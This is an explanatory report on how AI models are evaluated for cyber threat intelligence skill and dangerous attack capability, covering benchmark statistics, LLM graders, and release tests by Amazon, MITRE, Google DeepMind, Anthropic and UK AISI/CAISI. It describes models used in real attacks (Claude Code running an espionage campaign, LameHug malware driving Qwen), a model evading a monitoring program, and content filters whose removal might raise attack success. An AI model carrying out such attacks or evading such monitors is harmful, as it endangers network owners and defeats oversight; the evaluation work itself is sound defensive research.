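When two models answer the same questions, comparing their separate margins of error ignores which questions each got right. Suppose model A gets 60 of 100 questions right and model B gets 66. Only the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong help to separate them. If B alone was right on eight and A alone on two, the margin of error on B's six-point lead is about six points, so the lead is borderline. If B alone was right on 23 and A alone on 17, the margin is about 12 points, and the lead could easily be chance.

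Evaluators can also estimate uncertainty by resampling. They draw as many questions as the test contains, at random and allowing repeats, and recalculate the scores. They repeat this thousands of times to see how much the results vary. Berriche and colleagues did this 5,000 times, using the same draw for every model. Each rank change of three places or more kept its direction in at least 97.7% of the draws, so the choice of questions doesn't explain the changes. For a test like CyberSOCEval, where many questions share a report, the evaluator should draw whole reports, because drawing single questions makes the margin of error too small.

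None of these calculations covers the variation between repeated runs of the same model.

### Language models as graders

Evaluators increasingly use another language model to grade the answers, because simple programs misread so many of them. The audit's common procedure used GPT-5.4, with instructions to copy out the tested model's final answer, without correcting or completing it, and then compare it with the key. In one case, Llama 3.3 first correctly identified a flaw as CWE-79, but then went back and forth between other types and never gave a final answer. The grader recorded no answer, whereas a program that searched the whole response for the right identifier would have given credit.

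Berriche and colleagues checked the grader, GPT-5.4, against human reviewers and a second model. The reviewers agreed with all 80 decisions in a random sample and with 113 of 120 (94%) in a sample of deliberately difficult cases. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then re-marked the stored answers of the nine other models and reached the same verdict 99.6% of the time. GPT-5.4's own answers scored only 0.22 points higher under its own marking than under Sonnet's, so any bias towards its own answers was too small to matter.

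This is good evidence that a language model can score short answers against a definite key. About 85% of the grader's 486,620 decisions were on multiple-choice questions. Sonnet's second marking also left out CTIBench's attribution task, where the grader has to know which names refer to the same group. If two graders have learned the same mistaken alias, they will agree and both be wrong. An evaluator can reduce this risk by giving the grader a list of accepted names for each question.

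Scoring a written report is different because the grader has to judge how clear and complete the text is. The GPT-4o grader in CyberThreat-Eval needed two rounds of changes before it matched the experts. Evaluators should test such a grader on expert-scored reports that were not used to write its instructions. The test should include long, confident reports with factual errors, since a grader may reward their style.

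Grading instructions need checking for each task, even when the answers are short. One true-or-false task had instructions for the grader to expect an option letter. Agreement between the two graders was unusually low on that task, and the researchers found and corrected the mismatch before calculating the scores.

For most threat-intelligence tests, it makes sense to let a program mark every answer that follows the requested format and send only the rest to a grader. This is cheaper, and anyone can reproduce the program's marks exactly. People should check a random sample of the grader's decisions. If the grader fails to respond, the evaluator should run it again and not count the failure against the tested model.

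Lenient scoring isn't always appropriate. Berriche and colleagues found that none of the eight tests is meant to measure whether a model follows a format, so they ignored differences in format. But for a team that feeds a model's answers straight into a ticketing system, an answer in a format the system can't read is a failure.

### Limits of the audit

The audit tests whether a score is repeatable, but a repeatable score can still measure the wrong thing, such as recall of ATT&CK identifiers instead of skill at investigation.

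Berriche and colleagues name four choices in the common procedure that reasonable evaluators might make differently: using a language model to read the answers, counting unreadable answers as wrong, refusing credit for related groups, and letting models write their answers. Instead of having models write answers, evaluators can compare the probabilities that a model assigns to each option. On RedSage-Bench, Gemma-4 scored 86.6% with probabilities and 45.7% with written answers, while Qwen3.6 scored 59.2% and 85.9%. Neither method is better for every model, although a security team will nearly always use written answers.

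The researchers tested ten models in April and May 2026, and only two were closed models from leading developers, so the faults may affect the best current models less or differently. They didn't measure how much scores vary between repeated runs. They turned off the content filters for the two closed models, so a team using the ordinary service might get refusals that did not occur in the audit.

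### What to record and publish

Berriche and colleagues recommend publishing a separate record for each task, because tasks in the same test often follow different procedures. The list below is based on theirs and adds chance levels, sampling error and refusals. An evaluator with a private dataset can publish everything in the list except the questions, the answer key and the raw responses.

- The name and version of the dataset, the number of questions scored, and the reason for leaving any out.
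- The source of each answer key, with the dates or versions of the CVE, CWE, CVSS and ATT&CK data behind it.
- The full prompt, including any system instructions, worked examples and formatting.
- The exact model name, the date of the run, and any tools or search the model could use.
- The settings for randomness, response length, reasoning and stopping characters, and the number of runs.
- The program that extracted the answers, or the grader's name, version, settings and instructions, with the results of human checks on its decisions.
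- The scoring rule, including how it treats aliases, related groups, partly correct lists and unreadable answers.
- The numbers of right, wrong, unreadable and refused answers for each task, and the number of questions that went into each percentage.
- The method of averaging within a task and across tasks, with the weights.
- The chance level, including the best constant answer where there is one, and the margin of error for each score and each comparison between models.
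- Any known faults in the answer key, and the scores with and without the affected questions.
- The raw responses, so that others can mark them again under a different rule.

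## Using threat intelligence to judge dangerous capability

When deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release, developers have asked it questions about threat intelligence and have used threat intelligence to choose which parts of an attack to test. The Ardmoor report could serve either purpose. An evaluator could ask the model which ATT&CK technique covers stopping a detection agent, or build an exercise in which the model has to get past such an agent, as the intruder had to.

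### Amazon's release tests

In July 2025, Amazon compared its Nova Premier model with the model's predecessor on a collection of public security questions and 40 public capture-the-flag challenges (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier*). In a capture-the-flag challenge, the model has to break into a small system or solve a puzzle to find a hidden string of text. Nova Premier did clearly better than its predecessor on the questions but about the same on the challenges. The researchers concluded that the extra security knowledge had not made the model more able to carry out real attacks.

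The records of individual attempts make this conclusion less certain. Nova Premier solved one simple challenge by recognising that a program was compressed and unpacking it. In another, it planned an attack on a Python program, but a content filter stopped it from writing the final piece. On several cryptographic puzzles, it described a suitable method but never finished. Krishna and colleagues think this probably reflects training for caution more than a lack of technical knowledge, but they report no run that would distinguish the two. If they are right, the score partly measures the safeguards, and someone who got around them might get better results from the model.

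METR, which tests models for dangerous abilities, raised a similar concern about the part of the assessment it reviewed, on automated AI research. Filters had also been active during some of those trials, and METR advised repeating them with the safeguards off.

In January 2026, Amazon tested Nova 2.0 Lite on CTIBench and two other sets of security questions, CyberMetric and SECURE-CWET (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework*). The model scored above 85% on CyberMetric and SECURE-CWET. On 40 practical challenges, it scored up to 7.5% higher than Nova 1.0 Pro, which would be three more challenges if the figure means percentage points. Chance could easily produce a gap of that size. The gain appeared when the model had step-by-step guidance, and most of it came from easy challenges.

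Experts then tested Nova 2.0 Lite on Hack The Box, a service with simulated company networks and private challenges that have no published solutions. The model first worked alone, then with extra context where it had failed, and finally with a person's help. The testers saw a marginal improvement on cloud security tasks and judged the model below Amazon's threshold for concern.

Under that threshold, a model is too dangerous to release without further safeguards if it lets a non-expert find and exploit high-value vulnerabilities beyond what existing public tools and research allow. A CTIBench score can't show that a model has crossed the threshold, because anyone can look up nearly all the answers.

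The practical challenges are better evidence because the model has to exploit something. But the flaws were put there deliberately, and the scores aren't compared with what a non-expert could do using existing tools. The expert sessions come closest, with realistic networks and a human baseline, although an expert using a model may succeed where a beginner using the same model would not. The conclusion also refers to "moderately skilled actors" finding novel vulnerabilities, while the threshold refers to non-experts and doesn't require novel vulnerabilities.

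An uplift study would test the threshold more directly, by comparing how similar people perform the same tasks with and without the model. Amazon's report describes such a study with nearly 800 participants for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but none for cyberattacks. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes one for cyberattacks, with participants of several skill levels and models from 2025 such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. On three complete attack chains, the differences between people with and without AI were mostly too small to distinguish from chance, though this doesn't prove that the models made no difference.

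### Knowing an attack and carrying it out

MITRE's OCCULT framework tests a model's knowledge of cyberattacks separately from its ability to carry them out. *OCCULT* (Kouremetis, Dotter and colleagues, 2025) describes a multiple-choice test of offensive knowledge, the Threat Actor Competency Test for LLMs (TACTL). DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model, was the first the team had seen answer over 90% of the questions correctly. In other tests, models act as attackers in CyberLayer, MITRE's simulation of a computer network. Newer Llama and Mixtral models did markedly better in these tests than earlier ones.

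MITRE engineers told Infosecurity Magazine in August 2025 that the simulation lets them watch a model collect passwords and move between machines. They can also measure how visible its actions would be to a defender. A multiple-choice question can't show any of this, because a model can pick the right next step from a list without having to come up with it, type the command or handle any errors.

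Knowledge scores can also rise without any change in attack ability. Training on public catalogues raised Llama 3.1 8B's score on AthenaBench, but that is no reason to consider the model more dangerous.

A low score isn't reassuring by itself either, because the model may have refused, as on GreyNoise's malware files, or the test software may have failed, as on SecEval. Suppose a model solves 6 of 40 challenges, and a filter interrupts 14 of the 34 failed attempts. The score is 15%, but without the filter the model might have solved anywhere from 6 to 20 challenges, or 15% to 50%. An evaluator who can't turn the filter off should publish that range. A limit on the number of steps can also lower the score, and a real attacker can let the model run for longer or give it better tools.

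Even a weak model can be useful to an attacker. In July 2025 Ukraine's national incident response team reported LameHug, malware that Infosecurity Magazine links to the Russian group APT28. The program contained task descriptions in ordinary language instead of malicious code, which left less for a file scanner to recognise. It sent the descriptions to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open-weight model, and ran the commands it returned. People had scripted all the decisions, and a MITRE engineer called the operation "fairly primitive". A developer could not have predicted this use from a model's score on a knowledge test, but an evaluator who reads about it can test whether a model will do the same job.

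### From recorded attempts to 50 challenges

One way to build attack tests from threat intelligence is to write a task for each technique in ATT&CK, as *Catastrophic Cyber Capabilities Benchmark (3CB)* (2024) does. For technique T1563, for example, the model has to hijack a remote-login session and retrieve a hidden string. This approach makes it easy to see which techniques the test covers, but ATT&CK doesn't show which techniques would matter most if AI made them easier to carry out.

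To help set those priorities, Google DeepMind began with more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, which Google's threat intelligence staff had catalogued (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025, *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*). Many of the paper's examples are modest, such as looking up known vulnerabilities, researching a target's staff or making a fraudulent email more persuasive.

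The team combined these records with incident databases, security companies' reports and expert opinion, then chose a representative set of attacks, favouring those that are common, do serious damage and seem likely to benefit from AI. The team reports seven attack patterns but lists only six: phishing, malicious software, flooding a service with traffic, intercepting communications, inserting commands into a website's database queries, and exploiting previously unknown flaws.

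Next, the team looked for bottlenecks, the steps in each attack that take a lot of time, labour or expertise, or that are hard to repeat against many targets. Suppose an attack takes 100 hours, including 80 to find a flaw and 5 to write a deceptive email. A model that halved the time spent on the email would save 2.5 hours, whereas halving the search for a flaw would save 40. Making a bottleneck easier could also let people carry out attacks they couldn't manage before.

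Rodriguez and colleagues worked with outside organisations to write 50 challenges aimed at these bottlenecks. They didn't use public challenges, which a model might have seen in training. Some challenges involve exploiting a flaw in a single program or machine, others avoiding detection, and others working through a simulated network. Eighteen of the challenges are variants of the other 32, so the set covers fewer than 50 distinct problems.

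Gemini 2.0 Flash, the model tested, solved 12 of the 50 challenges. It succeeded in 209 of 1,270 attempts (16%), with a limit of 30 commands per attempt. According to the paper's text, it solved six of eight easy challenges, four of 28 medium ones and none of the 12 hard ones, but the paper's list of solved challenges includes one labelled hard, with a 10% success rate. The team concluded that the model lacked the skills for real operations and could not significantly assist high-impact attacks.

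The results by skill are more useful for planning tests. The model solved 40% of the challenges on staying hidden but 6.25% of those on exploiting vulnerabilities. The second figure may reflect one success in 16, in which case one more would have doubled it. In one challenge, the model had to search a large set of files without being detected by a monitoring program. It succeeded in 50% of attempts when it could see how the monitor worked and 5% when it couldn't. Rodriguez and colleagues argue that evaluators have concentrated on exploits and neglected evasion, where AI may already help more. At Ardmoor, a test that ended with the crafted web request at 02:14 would have missed the shutdown of the detection agent at 02:25.

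The framework depends on estimates of the time and effort an attack takes, which threat intelligence rarely contains. Ardmoor's logs show that 11 minutes passed between the break-in and the end of the agent's recording, but not whether the intruder spent an hour or a month preparing the web request. Experts have to judge which steps take a lot of time and effort, and they may be wrong. The team also proposes to combine its measurements into a score for how much of this a model saves attackers, but its published results are mainly success rates. Measuring the saving would require timing people on the same step with and without the model.

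### What attackers asked Claude to do

Anthropic has published a more detailed record of misuse. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarised each account's actions and matched them to ATT&CK, producing 13,873 observations.

The accounts most often used Claude to prepare tools. Of these accounts, 560 (67%) used it to develop malicious software, and 64.7% used it to disguise files or information. For 54.9%, the activity included impairing defences, which is still labelled T1562 because the mapping uses version 18 of ATT&CK. Only 54 accounts (6.5%) used Claude for lateral movement, going from one compromised machine to others on the same network.

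Anthropic's risk scores suggest that weighting tests by these frequencies would be a mistake. Malware development would count about ten times as much as lateral movement, the technique that was the strongest marker of high risk. Anthropic scored each account from 0 to 100, based on the threat the user posed, how much the model contributed and the actual or potential impact. The 54 accounts that used Claude for lateral movement averaged 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. However, part of this difference may come from the scoring formula, which gives lateral movement one of the highest weights.

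Guru and colleagues add the parts of the score instead of multiplying them. With multiplication, one missing part would reduce the total to zero, so someone who builds working malware but hasn't yet used it on a victim would appear harmless. The drawback of adding is that the score measures how concerning an account is, not how likely an attack is to succeed. An evaluator can use it to choose what to test but shouldn't treat it as a measure of harm.

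The number of techniques an account used was a poor guide to risk. Its correlation with the risk score was 0.27, so it accounted for only about 7% of the variation. The group behind an espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025 received the maximum score of 100 but used 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk accounts. The group stood out because it had connected Claude Code to hacking tools and let it carry out successive stages of the attack and choose what to do next.

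ATT&CK has no identifier for planning a long attack. Separate tasks for each technique would also miss this ability, because a model could pass most of them without it. To test for it, an evaluator needs an exercise in which the result of one step determines what is possible in the next.

### What the record leaves out

Google and Anthropic can study only the attempts at misuse that they detect. Google's analysis of Gemini use covered known state-linked groups, so it left out groups that nobody has identified. Anthropic selected accounts whose activity it could describe in enough detail to map, which probably excluded careful users who spread innocent-looking requests over many accounts. People who run an open-weight model on their own machines don't appear in any developer's logs.

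Changes over time are also hard to interpret. The share of Anthropic's accounts with at least medium risk rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Attackers may have become more ambitious, but Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. An evaluator could therefore mistake better monitoring for a change in attackers' behavior.

The record also describes what attackers did with earlier models, so it can go out of date within months. Participants in RAND's earlier study almost never completed the harder challenges, even with AI. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, found that the AI available in April 2026 made attack skills much more widely available, including to people without special expertise. Anthropic's record stops a month earlier. Lateral movement may be rare in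 that record because the models of the time were poor at it. If so, a better model could quickly raise the figure.

An evaluator who tested only recorded uses would therefore miss what a new model makes possible for the first time. Google DeepMind's approach partly avoids this problem because it includes attacks the team expects in future. Finding an unknown flaw is expensive for human attackers, so it is worth testing whether a model can do it, even if no banned account has ever managed it with AI.

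### Whether capability scores measure risk

*LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, 2025) argues that even a good test of attack ability doesn't measure risk, because a risk assessment must identify a hazard and estimate both how often it will occur and how much damage it will do. A benchmark identifies the hazard and helps estimate how often it will occur, since attackers are more likely to use a model that works. Their choice also depends on whether the model saves them money, helps them reach more victims, requires little skill and helps them avoid detection. The damage depends on who the attackers are, whether the method is new and how many more people can now attack.

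Lukošiūtė and Swanda use phishing as one example. Language models can write convincing emails, yet the FBI's complaint centre saw no notable rise in reported phishing in 2023, the year after ChatGPT's release. Another organisation recorded a sudden drop, which it attributed to the closure of a service that gave away free domain names. Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that writing the email was probably not what held attackers back, though they accept that slow adoption could also explain the figures.

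They also tested how well chatbots help an attacker with small tasks. They wrote 100 requests based on ATT&CK techniques, in the words an ordinary technical user might choose. One request was for a way to search part of a Linux system for stored access keys. GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro answered at least 90% of the requests, and between 33% and 55% of their answers were correct. The same models complied with only 8% to 34% of the openly criminal requests in another test, HarmBench. An evaluator who asks bluntly for help with a crime will therefore learn little about what a model would give an attacker who asks more carefully.

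Lukošiūtė and Swanda rated the risk as only moderate, even though the scores alone might suggest that the models were dangerous. They reasoned that this kind of help speeds up known methods and still requires technical knowledge. They made this judgement about models from 2024, without measurements of how much faster attackers worked or how many more people could attack.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda discuss the best objection to their view, which is that nobody can reliably predict which abilities will become dangerous. An ability that attackers ignore today may become useful when prices fall or someone builds a better tool around the model, so testing many abilities gives early warning. They answer that researchers can't test everything and should concentrate on abilities likely to cause harm.

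The reply is strong when the decision is whether to release a model. Evidence of how attackers use a model appears only after they have it, and a developer can't take back weights it has published. A fair test of ability can also rule out a danger, even though it can't establish one. A model that really can't complete a step won't help anyone complete it. If the model can complete the step, the developer still has to ask who would use it, for what, and whether they could already do the same without it.

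### Testing attacks directly

Government evaluators now test models by having them attack software and networks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, within a week of its release in July 2026. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports results from two tests, neither of which uses knowledge questions.

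ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model a known vulnerability in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and measures how far it gets towards a working attack. It uses 41 vulnerabilities, all from after 2023. The milestones run from reproducing a crash to making the program run code of the attacker's choice, the most serious outcome. Kimi K3 scored 32% overall, against 24% for GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model. Kimi K3 never reached the final milestone, while the leading models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 vulnerabilities.

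"The Last Ones" is a simulated company network with about 20 machines. A full attack on it has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable US models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts.

That single success matters more than the average for judging danger, because an attacker can try repeatedly. If the true success rate is 10% and attempts are independent, ten attempts give a 65% chance of at least one success. But a result from only ten attempts is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 2% to 40%. On a real network, a failed attempt might alert the defenders and make the next one less likely to succeed.

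The two results also show that one low score can't rule out attack ability in general. Kimi K3 scored zero on the final milestone of ExploitBench, yet it could sometimes break into a weakly defended network from start to finish. V8 is a single, demanding target, and many attacks don't require exploiting anything like it.

UK AISI and CAISI tested the US closed models with their system-level safeguards off, and Kimi K3 attempted the attacks despite its own safeguards. The scores therefore estimate what the models can do, though the ordinary versions of the US models might refuse to attempt the attacks. The evaluators call their results preliminary because Kimi K3's hosting arrangements limited them to a few tests. AISI also has narrower tasks that test individual skills at four levels of difficulty.

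AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) updates the comparison with leading models. It reports that Kimi K3's successor, released in October, matched Anthropic's model from June on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. Neither model completed AISI's hardest network.

"The Last Ones" has no active defenders, doesn't penalise actions that would set off alerts, and starts after the attacker has gained access to the network. Threat intelligence can show which of these simplifications matter. Google DeepMind's challenges and Anthropic's banned accounts both suggest that attackers want help staying hidden, which "The Last Ones" doesn't test. An exercise modelled on the Ardmoor intrusion would start outside the file-transfer server, leave the detection agent running, and end the attempt if a defender noticed the model in time to stop it.
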